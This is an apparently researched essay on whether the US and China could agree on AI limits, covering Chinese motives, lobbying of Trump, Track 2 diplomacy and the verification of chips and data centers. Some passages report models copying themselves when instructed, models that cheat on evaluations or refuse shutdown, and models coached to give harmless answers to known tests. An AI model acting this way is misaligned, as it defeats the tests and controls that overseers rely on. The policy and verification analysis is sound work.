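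The Party also means something broader by "control" than most Western safety researchers do. State Security Minister Chen Yixin has said that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an analysis of the new framework in South Korea's OhmyNews, says the risks it covers include both illegal content that threatens the state's ideology and models that cheat on evaluations or refuse to shut down. American and Chinese negotiators could agree that AI must remain "under human control" while disagreeing about who should control it and for what purpose.

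A leader worried about control may still not want a treaty, because Xi can regulate Chinese companies without Trump's help. A treaty would help only against dangers from abroad. Chen described one in September, when he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chinese regulators have no authority over those models. That gives Beijing a reason to want a channel for communicating about incidents and perhaps limits on American systems, but also a reason to build comparable systems of its own. Chen's stated remedy was to strengthen China's AI security. A treaty with foreign inspectors would also weaken the Party's control over what outsiders learn about China's technology.

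### Stable relations and the price of chips

In November, two days after Washington tightened its chip rules, Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at Shenzhen's airport. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and that "Trump is Xi's best option". She thought Xi's team should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Xi may also want a quiet year in 2027, when a Party congress will choose the next leadership.

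A desire for stable relations probably explains much of what China has agreed to on AI so far. But a dialogue can serve that aim simply by taking place, and it can stop when relations worsen. The two countries held rare talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI dialogue that exists mainly to steady the relationship could end the same way, when the two governments most need to talk. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings, but warned against "excessive illusions" that summits would change relations in substance.

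Relief from export controls is an economic concession, but it is hard to separate from the other incentives. The analysts at Fudan call chips the most consequential and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. According to OhmyNews, the new Chinese framework lists supply chains cut by foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" safety risks, and its principles include a right not to be forced to take sides.

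How far an AI deal can be separated from chip export controls depends on how broad the deal is. China agreed to human control over nuclear launches in 2024 and to the incident channel this September while American export controls stayed in force, so it does not demand chips in return for every narrow commitment. A broad deal would be harder to separate because it would probably cap computing power, which the controls already limit for China alone. Beijing could hardly negotiate a common cap without bringing up the lower limit it already faces.

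Relief from chip controls on American terms may be worth less to Beijing than Washington thinks. Under rules issued in January, Nvidia's H200 chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. The Fudan analysts write that China worries about tampering, and that accepting such terms could amount to recognizing Washington's authority over the supply chain. They expect Beijing to refuse "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access. The dispute is therefore about status as well as money, because China objects to needing permission. That permission also becomes less valuable as China's own industry grows, and Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41% of the country's AI accelerator shipments in 2025.

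### Why Beijing distrusts limits

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety talk is meant to hold China back. Amodei's September proposal included independent evaluators, common safety standards and international cooperation, and he said he did not want to halt AI. But he also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten export controls on China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Americans would manage the slowdown while restricting China's access to technology.

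The state newspaper Global Times drew that conclusion. Its editorial, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, accused Amodei of trying to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Global Times is often harsher than the government, but Xi has made a milder version of the same complaint. In the Chinese original of his July speech, he follows his call to keep AI under human control directly with a call to oppose stretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above that of others. Bessent lent support to this complaint in May when he said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world".

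The suspicion has older roots. After the First Opium War, Britain made the Qing dynasty sign the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, which ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. Further treaties exempted foreigners from Chinese courts and took away China's power to set its tariffs. Chinese schools teach these "unequal treaties" as the start of a century of humiliation. A leader who promises national rejuvenation would not want to sign an agreement that critics could compare to those treaties. But the evidence that this memory shapes Chinese AI policy is indirect, and it bears more on the form of an agreement than on whether China would sign one. China has signed hundreds of treaties since 1949, and it usually demands that obligations be equal.

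China's record on arms control is closer evidence. China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of its first three signatories, and tested its own bomb the next year. When Trump's first administration pressed China to join its nuclear talks with Russia, the Chinese arms control official Fu Cong replied in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The United States had well over ten times as many warheads at the time.

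Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal partly as a political tool. They expect visible strength to make Washington accept China's rise and treat it with more restraint. That reasoning favors building up first and negotiating afterward. If Xi thinks about AI in the same way, American appeals to sign now, while the United States is ahead, would make him more inclined to wait. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, the state that is behind needs a much worse catastrophe before it will join a pause.

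However, China has accepted limits while behind at least once. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, after 45 nuclear tests to America's more than 1,000. It had hurried to finish a last series of tests that July and still has not ratified the treaty, but as far as is publicly known, it has not tested since. The treaty set the same obligation for everyone, and by then China had what it thought it needed. On AI, the Fudan analysts cite a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March. Chinese leaders who believe that figure may expect to be in a comfortable position soon and prefer to wait until then to sign.

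### Scientists who worry

China's safety research suggests a more sympathetic audience for a treaty than its diplomacy does. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models could copy themselves onto a computer without human help, an American one in 50% of trials and a Chinese one in 90%. The researchers had given the models software tools and told them to replicate, so the trials tested ability rather than any tendency to escape. They still called for international cooperation on the danger. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Werbach notes that China also set up a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes that year.

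Several eminent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Western colleagues, arguing that governments must be prepared to halt development of AI that shows worrying capabilities. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Paris earlier that year that hostility between China and the United States was hindering efforts to manage AI's risks. Unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists have produced similar statements.

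Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. This means Chinese officials could staff a serious negotiation and would understand what it was about. It is weaker evidence that they want one. The government allows these scientists to speak, and some of their concerns have appeared in official frameworks, but their call for a ban has not.

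### What is known of Xi's own views

Xi gives few interviews and rarely speaks in public without a text prepared by officials. His Shanghai speech is the best guide to his position, and it does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, but he has also urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. State media have published few of his apparently unscripted remarks on the subject. In one from July 2025, which concerned waste, he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

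A Chinese AI expert at the Tokyo meeting told Kulacki's group that AGI attracts some interest in China but does not drive Party policy, and that the government worries more about social, cultural and political disruption. Kulacki does not name the expert, who spoke a year ago, before Mythos and the July hacking incidents. If the expert was right, American campaigners who warn Xi about superintelligence would first have to convince him that it is coming. But the expert may have been wrong, or Xi may have changed his mind since, and people outside a small circle in Beijing might not know.

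Somewhat more is known about whom the leadership has listened to. In October 2018, the scientist Gao Wen gave the lecture at a Politburo study session on AI that Xi presided over.

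## Who can carry the argument to a leader, and does it work?

Two scientists are known to have lectured China's Politburo on AI: Gao Wen and then, in April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. At least one of them, Gao, opposes the limits that campaigners want. Party officials choose the speakers and review their texts beforehand, so a foreign campaigner has no obvious way to influence the lectures.

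Trump is far easier to reach than Xi. Executives telephone him, and one call in May stopped an executive order. Campaigners who want both presidents to lead a treaty have therefore tried mostly to persuade Trump.

### A campaign aimed at a dozen people

Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is the fullest example of a campaign to persuade one leader. It first courted governments in general, and an early funding appeal, Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, raised nothing. In 2025 it turned to the people around Trump. The coalition believes that Xi already favors global rules, which makes Trump the "bottleneck", and that about a dozen people could persuade him. It expects that if three or four of them privately agreed to approach Trump together, he would act and Xi would follow.

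The coalition's main tool is a 356-page memo that profiles more than 14 people, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Pope Leo XIV. It describes each person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests how to persuade them. The pitch to Trump would present a treaty as his signature achievement and as "peace through strength". It would also mention that Baruch presented the 1946 plan on the day Trump was born.

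The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI runs on about $7,500 a month, which pays for a full-time director and a part-time chief operating officer. In autumn 2026 it told donors that it had spent $70,000 and about 2,000 hours of unpaid work. The $70,000 seems to leave out a $45,000 award that Guerreschi had announced a few months earlier. Even with the award, the coalition has raised about a thousandth of the money behind Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI rules.

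The coalition's results are self-reported. It says that a tour of the United States in October 2025 produced more than 85 contacts, when it had expected 15 to 20. They included 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each important meeting cost about $180. But the coalition's accounts of the tour differ. The 85 are "contacts" in one and "meetings" in another, while a third counts 26 meetings with staff at the AI companies. By autumn 2026 the coalition had held a roundtable in Washington and claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve power brokers it had identified, without naming them. It had hoped for five to eight substantive meetings with such people during 2026, but its autumn update doesn't include a count.

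These figures measure access, which has had no visible effect on policy. Press accounts of Trump's AI decisions this year credit David Sacks, Scott Bessent, Susie Wiles and technology executives, not the coalition.

In 2025 the coalition estimated that it had a 5 to 15% chance of influencing Trump and that, if it did, he would have a 10 to 30% chance of succeeding. It offered no data for either estimate. Multiplying them gives a combined chance of 0.5 to 4.5%, and the coalition settled on 1 to 3%. It also said that the window for action would close after 2025, but it is still campaigning.

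### The objections on LessWrong

Guerreschi put his case to LessWrong, where many people who worry about AI write, and met a good deal of doubt. His main critic there argued that Trump has rejected treaties and cooperation and will most likely go on rejecting them, so campaigners would do better to help remove him from office. Guerreschi replied that removal was very unlikely, and that Vance, who would take over, would suit the plan even better.

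He also pointed the critic to a list of 22 non-financial reasons Trump might agree to lead a treaty. The critic complained that many of them treated evidence against a treaty as a reason to expect a surprise, even though surprises usually don't happen. The complaint seems fair. When the Pentagon announced a wartime-style AI mobilization in January, for example, the coalition published a post arguing that this made a treaty more likely.

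However, Trump's record on AI is less settled than the critic assumed. After he dropped the order on AI testing in May, a senior White House official said it was "postponed", not canceled. The official could imagine Trump hearing the case again and answering, "Yeah, that sounds logical", according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*. Trump signed a weaker order within weeks. Someone who changes his mind this easily can be persuaded to back a treaty, but he can also be talked out of it later. That is a serious problem because a treaty would need his support through months of drafting and a Senate vote.

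The critic's second objection was that money decides Trump's AI policy, so the companies that want speed will always win. Some evidence supports this. Musk spent at least $250 million on Trump's 2024 campaign. According to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, Trump rejected a proposed industry-funded regulator in September on the advice of Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. But he may have taken their advice simply because he agreed with it.

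An experiment on Congress gives cleaner evidence about access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors, and senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

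The donors also don't all want the same thing. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Musk has expressed support for Amodei's position, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future. But *Donald Trump's untenable strategy for AI*, an Economist article published in Hindustan Times, concluded in October that the opponents of regulation had so far prevailed.

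A friendlier reader, who planned to donate, worried that the coalition's people were too odd and too poorly connected to persuade powerful people. Guerreschi answered that he had grown up among the very wealthy, with summers on Sardinia's Emerald Coast and years in Miami Beach, and he cited the 85 meetings. He added that the coalition needed to persuade only two key people, such as Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and could then use its memo to convince the others.

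Events have partly tested that idea. By October both men had pushed for more regulation, without any visible help from the coalition, and Altman and the Pope had issued their own warnings. This public agreement among several of the coalition's targets did not persuade Trump, who denounced a conspiracy. The theory could still be right, because the coalition has in mind a private, joint appeal for a treaty, and nobody is known to have made one.

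### Is it right to profile the people you want to persuade?

Studying a leader before negotiating with him is normal. In 1978, the CIA gave Jimmy Carter personality profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat before he brought them together at Camp David. Lobbyists also routinely study the people they want to persuade, though less carefully.

The ethical question is how the persuader uses the profile. A campaigner who learns from it that a treasury secretary worries about banks can start with the danger to banks, which is real and which the secretary can check. But a campaigner can also try to use a president's vanity to get a signature that the president would refuse on reflection. Guerreschi accepts some persuasion of the second kind. He wrote that people around Trump might persuade him "even if for the wrong reason", and gave vanity as an example.

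Guerreschi could reasonably say that motives hardly matter if the alternative is human extinction, but anyone sure enough of a cause can say the same, including people who think America must win the race no matter what. A treaty would also bind many millions of people who had no part in the conversation, although a Senate vote would give their representatives a say.

The coalition publishes its memo, so the people profiled in it can read what it says about them. This makes manipulation harder, but it also lets other governments read the coalition's messages. *The ASI Race* (Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, 2026), a draft program for a symposium in Rome, asks whether a US–China deal could "contain China". Chinese officials who already suspect that safety talk is meant to hold their country back would see this as confirmation, even though the coalition wants Xi to co-lead the treaty.

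Flattery can also make a leader less willing to change course. *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), a study of chief executives by Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern, found that those who received more flattery and agreement had more confidence in their own judgment and were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. If presidents react the same way, praising Trump's instincts could make him more committed to racing. Trying to alarm him is also risky, because he may treat a warning as an attack, as he did with Amodei's in September.

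### What an insider could do

People who already work for Trump have achieved more, and Bessent is the best documented example. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he was early to warn about Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. He also worked with Wiles, the chief of staff, to repair relations with Anthropic, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had openly scorned. Wiles did not normally deal with AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's concern for the financial system. According to a source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), banks and other critical infrastructure operators trust Bessent as "a sober actor".

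Bessent had advantages that no outside campaign could match. He saw Trump regularly, the danger he described fell within his department's responsibilities, and he had something new to report, since Mythos had just shown what such models could do. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits the model itself with the administration's change of direction that spring.

Even so, he lost at first. Sacks attended official briefings on the May order and reportedly indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing of new models. He then told Trump that the testing would become a licensing system in practice, as Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) recounts. Bessent and Wiles got Trump to sign a narrower order in June, but they could not save the proposed regulator in September.

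Bessent did better with China. He led the New York talks in September that prepared the new Dialogue, and said "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers" was very important. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the two sides kept American export controls out of their AI discussions, which probably made agreement easier. But Bessent had also warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. He is an effective advocate for a narrow deal, but nothing suggests he wants a broad one.

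An outside campaign can easily spend a year studying the wrong people. The coalition has given donors partial lists of its targets, which include Tulsi Gabbard, who no longer directs national intelligence, but not Bessent or Wiles.

### Companies that ask for a slowdown

AI companies have had Trump's attention for longer than the campaigners have. In June 2024, Brockman and a colleague showed him a preview of OpenAI's video generator, using it to show a golf course on the moon. Trump then asked what would happen if a foreign adversary used AI to impersonate him, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. This is one anecdote, but the danger he raised unprompted was concrete and involved him personally.

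The industry's message became much broader in the summer of 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted progress to be slow enough for people to understand and control the results, but did not say how to achieve this. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. After the hacking incidents in July, Anthropic called for the industry to soon adopt a legal and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote of slowing down together where necessary. The Center for American Progress noted in September that both companies had paused training after the incidents, but largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

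In September Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would do the same. Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be most effective, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. In November he published a second essay on pacing, with principles for legislation that included testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

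These calls should be persuasive, because companies that profit from AI are asking for limits on it. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a decision-maker can learn most from a biased adviser when the adviser recommends something against that bias. The logic resembles the hawk's advantage. But it works only if the listener agrees about the direction of the adviser's bias, and Trump's response to Amodei in September suggests that he saw a hidden motive. Anthropic has also warned about AI for years, so Trump learns little from another warning by Amodei. By Calvert's reasoning, he would learn far more from a request for a treaty by Sacks or Huang, but neither has made one.

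So far, the companies' appeals have not produced binding limits. Their technical help might be of more practical use, because two governments that wanted to slow AI development would need the companies to help define what to slow.

### Scientists and private envoys

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, who often report back to their governments. The best-known began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. They could discuss ideas that diplomats had no authority to raise.

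One of these ideas reached Khrushchev quickly. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic earthquake sensors that could detect underground nuclear tests. By December Khrushchev had offered to accept three such stations. But the offer did not end the dispute over inspections.

The clearest claim for the experts' influence concerns missile defenses. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea that such defenses make both sides less safe, because each side builds more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. In Adler's account, American strategists and scientists at universities and the RAND Corporation worked out this theory of arms control around 1960. The Kennedy administration adopted much of it, partly by hiring several of them. Others introduced it to the Soviets at Pugwash and similar meetings. Soviet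 participants resisted at first, and in June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending missile defenses to Lyndon Johnson. Five years later, Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Adler chose a case in which cooperation happened, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, since missile defenses were expensive and the Americans might have built better ones. His study shows how experts' ideas can reach a government, but not how much the ideas mattered on their own. It also shows that the process can take more than a decade, while many who want an AI treaty think they have only a few years.

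Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that few scientists could reach the top of the centralized Soviet system, but those who did could change policy quickly, as could a rival who replaced them. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised Gorbachev, and in 1986 he helped a private American group set up seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site while the Reagan administration was still testing nuclear weapons. An AI campaigner seeking a similar adviser in China would have to find someone Xi trusts, and outsiders don't know who that is.

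Private messengers have occasionally mattered too. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who campaigned against nuclear tests, visited Khrushchev in April 1963 with Kennedy's encouragement. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to allow three inspections because he believed Washington would accept that number, but the Americans then asked for eight. Cousins assured him that Kennedy sincerely wanted a ban. He then urged Kennedy to make a new approach, and in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech announcing talks in Moscow. Much of the story comes from Cousins himself. Both leaders already wanted a ban, so his success supports the idea that an outsider can clear up a misunderstanding between willing leaders. Guerreschi's coalition has the harder job of making one of two leaders willing.

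Unofficial talks on AI are well established. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear launches. The dialogue may have helped bring about that understanding, but no published record shows that it did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists.

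The new official Dialogue gives scientists a more direct route. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both governments send senior officials together with technical experts, and cites the stalled Geneva meeting of 2024 as a reason. It would limit the talks to a modest exchange of practices rather than negotiate anything like an arms treaty. The Center for American Progress made a more ambitious proposal for a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organizations to discuss pacing. It suggested that the Americans start by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and taking their questions. That would give Chinese officials evidence to take to their leaders, which may be the only way for an American scientist to influence Xi.

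### Another head of government

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, can raise the subject with Trump and Xi as a fellow leader, which no campaigner can do. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month, and Burnham wants the group's members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four proposed parts, none of which would cap AI's capabilities. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

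Burnham is one leader whom experts seem to have swayed. He took office in July and at first needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized reporting by Politico. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. But a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Because the attack and the advice came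 at the same time, it is hard to say which had more effect.

Calling for limits is also easier for Burnham than it would be for Trump, because restraining the leading American companies would not fall to him. The compact would need American and Chinese approval, and the people who spoke to Politico expected little progress at the Miami summit. One of them said Britain needed something close to a coalition of the willing. Gordon Brown used Britain's last G20 presidency, in 2009, to coordinate the response to the financial crisis, but by then every large economy was visibly suffering.

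British pressure on an American president has worked before. In March 1963 Harold Macmillan wrote to Kennedy urging another attempt at a test ban, and the two then sent Khrushchev a joint letter that led to the talks in Moscow. But Kennedy agreed with Macmillan. Trump does not agree with Burnham, so Burnham may get further by supplying material that the US and China can use. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit, and American and Chinese officials could borrow from them without signing anything in Manchester.

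### Experiments on policymakers

Nobody has run an experiment on heads of state, but researchers have tested whether evidence changes what lower officials do. In a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Informing mayors of this research made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

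Legislators also respond to information about what their voters want. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. A reliable poll on a specific AI agreement might influence senators, though a treaty would attract far more lobbying than that proposal did.

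The campaign group ControlAI is the closest comparison on AI itself. It had no contacts in the British Parliament in December 2024, and a year later more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, ranks this among the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British politics. They belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Their comparison has no control group, so it can't show how many of those politicians would have supported the call anyway. It does suggest that outsiders can win over many legislators when they ask each one only for a signature.

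A study by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville is less encouraging for people trying to warn leaders. The researchers showed policymakers the results of development programs and asked how their expectations changed. The policymakers adjusted their views more after good news than after bad news.

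## Could either side trust the other to comply?

Even a president who wanted an agreement would have to consider whether the other country would keep it. An analyst writing for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China has a poor record on its arms control commitments, and that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese officials can point to the agreements that Trump has abandoned. Neither government is likely to trust the other's word on matters of security, but some promises need far more checking than others.

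### Reporting incidents

Neither government could fully verify that the other was not hiding incidents from the channel agreed in September, because that would require proving that something did not happen. But this limitation does limited harm. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the victims could compare what they found with what the first country reported. A country that reports honestly also loses little if its rival doesn't.

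In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, as long as the country sharing it could tolerate some misuse.

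Incidents inside a laboratory are harder to verify because they leave no foreign victim. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices recording a data center's activity could back up a government's account of, for example, a model that tried to cheat on its safety tests. The devices would reveal nothing about data centers that lack them.

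### Testing models before release

A promise to test models before release requires more verification, because the other side would have to know that the tests took place, that the company released the same model it had tested, and that nobody had put an untested model into wide use.

Part of the checking is easy for American testers because nearly all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, and anyone can download and test them. Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models. But testers can download an open model only after its release, which is too late to stop the release.

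In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that checks on public products also miss private uses, such as a state's hacking operations. A dishonest developer might recognize the testers' questions and have the model give harmless answers. The tests are also limited because researchers still can't measure many dangers reliably.

For closed models, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both countries would build and guard. The developer would bring its model, the other side would bring secret tests, and only the results would leave the building. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that matches one exact set of data, would later let the developer prove that the model in use was the one tested. They judge that compliance with rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of work.

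### Keeping people in military decisions

After Shenzhen, Bessent described an understanding that would require a human to be involved before any major military operation begins, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither government has published rules or a way to check compliance. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Inspectors would not know what to look for until the governments answer that question.

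Even with a clear definition, the two sides would have little to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, which lacks a physical reading that trained experts on both sides would accept.

Harack and colleagues considered several substitutes. A country could open up a drone's design to show that its AI can't reach the firing mechanism, but this would reveal much else about the weapon, and a remote computer could still send the order to fire. It could instead prove that an approved AI model was installed, but its engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as very limited today and still limited after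 five years, which makes these rules harder to verify than rules on data centers.

Human involvement can also become a formality, since an officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

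Some promises don't need checking because each side would keep them anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as one of these, because neither country's decision depended on the other's. That reasoning is much weaker for drones and air defenses, where a faster machine could win the fight. Sun, writing at Tsinghua University in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, expects the sensitivity of nuclear forces to make openness difficult in the near term.

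### What a limit on training would require

In principle, limits on training are easier to verify than limits on weapons, because training happens in buildings full of specialized chips. But they require by far the most checking, since one large hidden site could defeat them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitors any above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each one sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second,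 16 would take about five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and might expose secrets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips will fail first.

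### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-speed memory, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss perhaps a million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and the sites Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the total.

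A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year. Researchers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method reveals little except location, but it misses chips in a warehouse or disconnected from the network, and a cheat could distort the timing by rerouting the signal or taking over a server.

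Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. They see such export checks as practice for a future treaty, but Beijing would more likely see them as enforcement of rules it rejects. American checks also would not cover Chinese-made chips unless China agreed to build in something similar.

### Satellites and power use

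Large data centers are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. Governments can look for the cooling equipment by satellite without anyone's permission, and this exposes few secrets that they could not already collect. Power records can reveal a site's steady, round-the-clock demand, but only if the local utility cooperates. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need to reach the level banned by the draft treaty, assuming the same speed per chip as above.

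| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months |

A program that sorts satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Satellites can therefore find large sites today if nobody is trying to hide them, but enforcing the draft treaty would require finding sites a tenth or a hundredth of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods, but nobody outside the agencies knows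 by how much.

Neither method shows what a data center is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a site's total power draw reveals little about its AI work if the building also houses other energy-intensive computing.

### Inspections

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and check that machines are running. Governments could start these inspections now, but inspectors can't tell from a visit what the chips did last month, and they would see the site's layout and equipment. Inspections are especially sensitive where a data center is on a military base.

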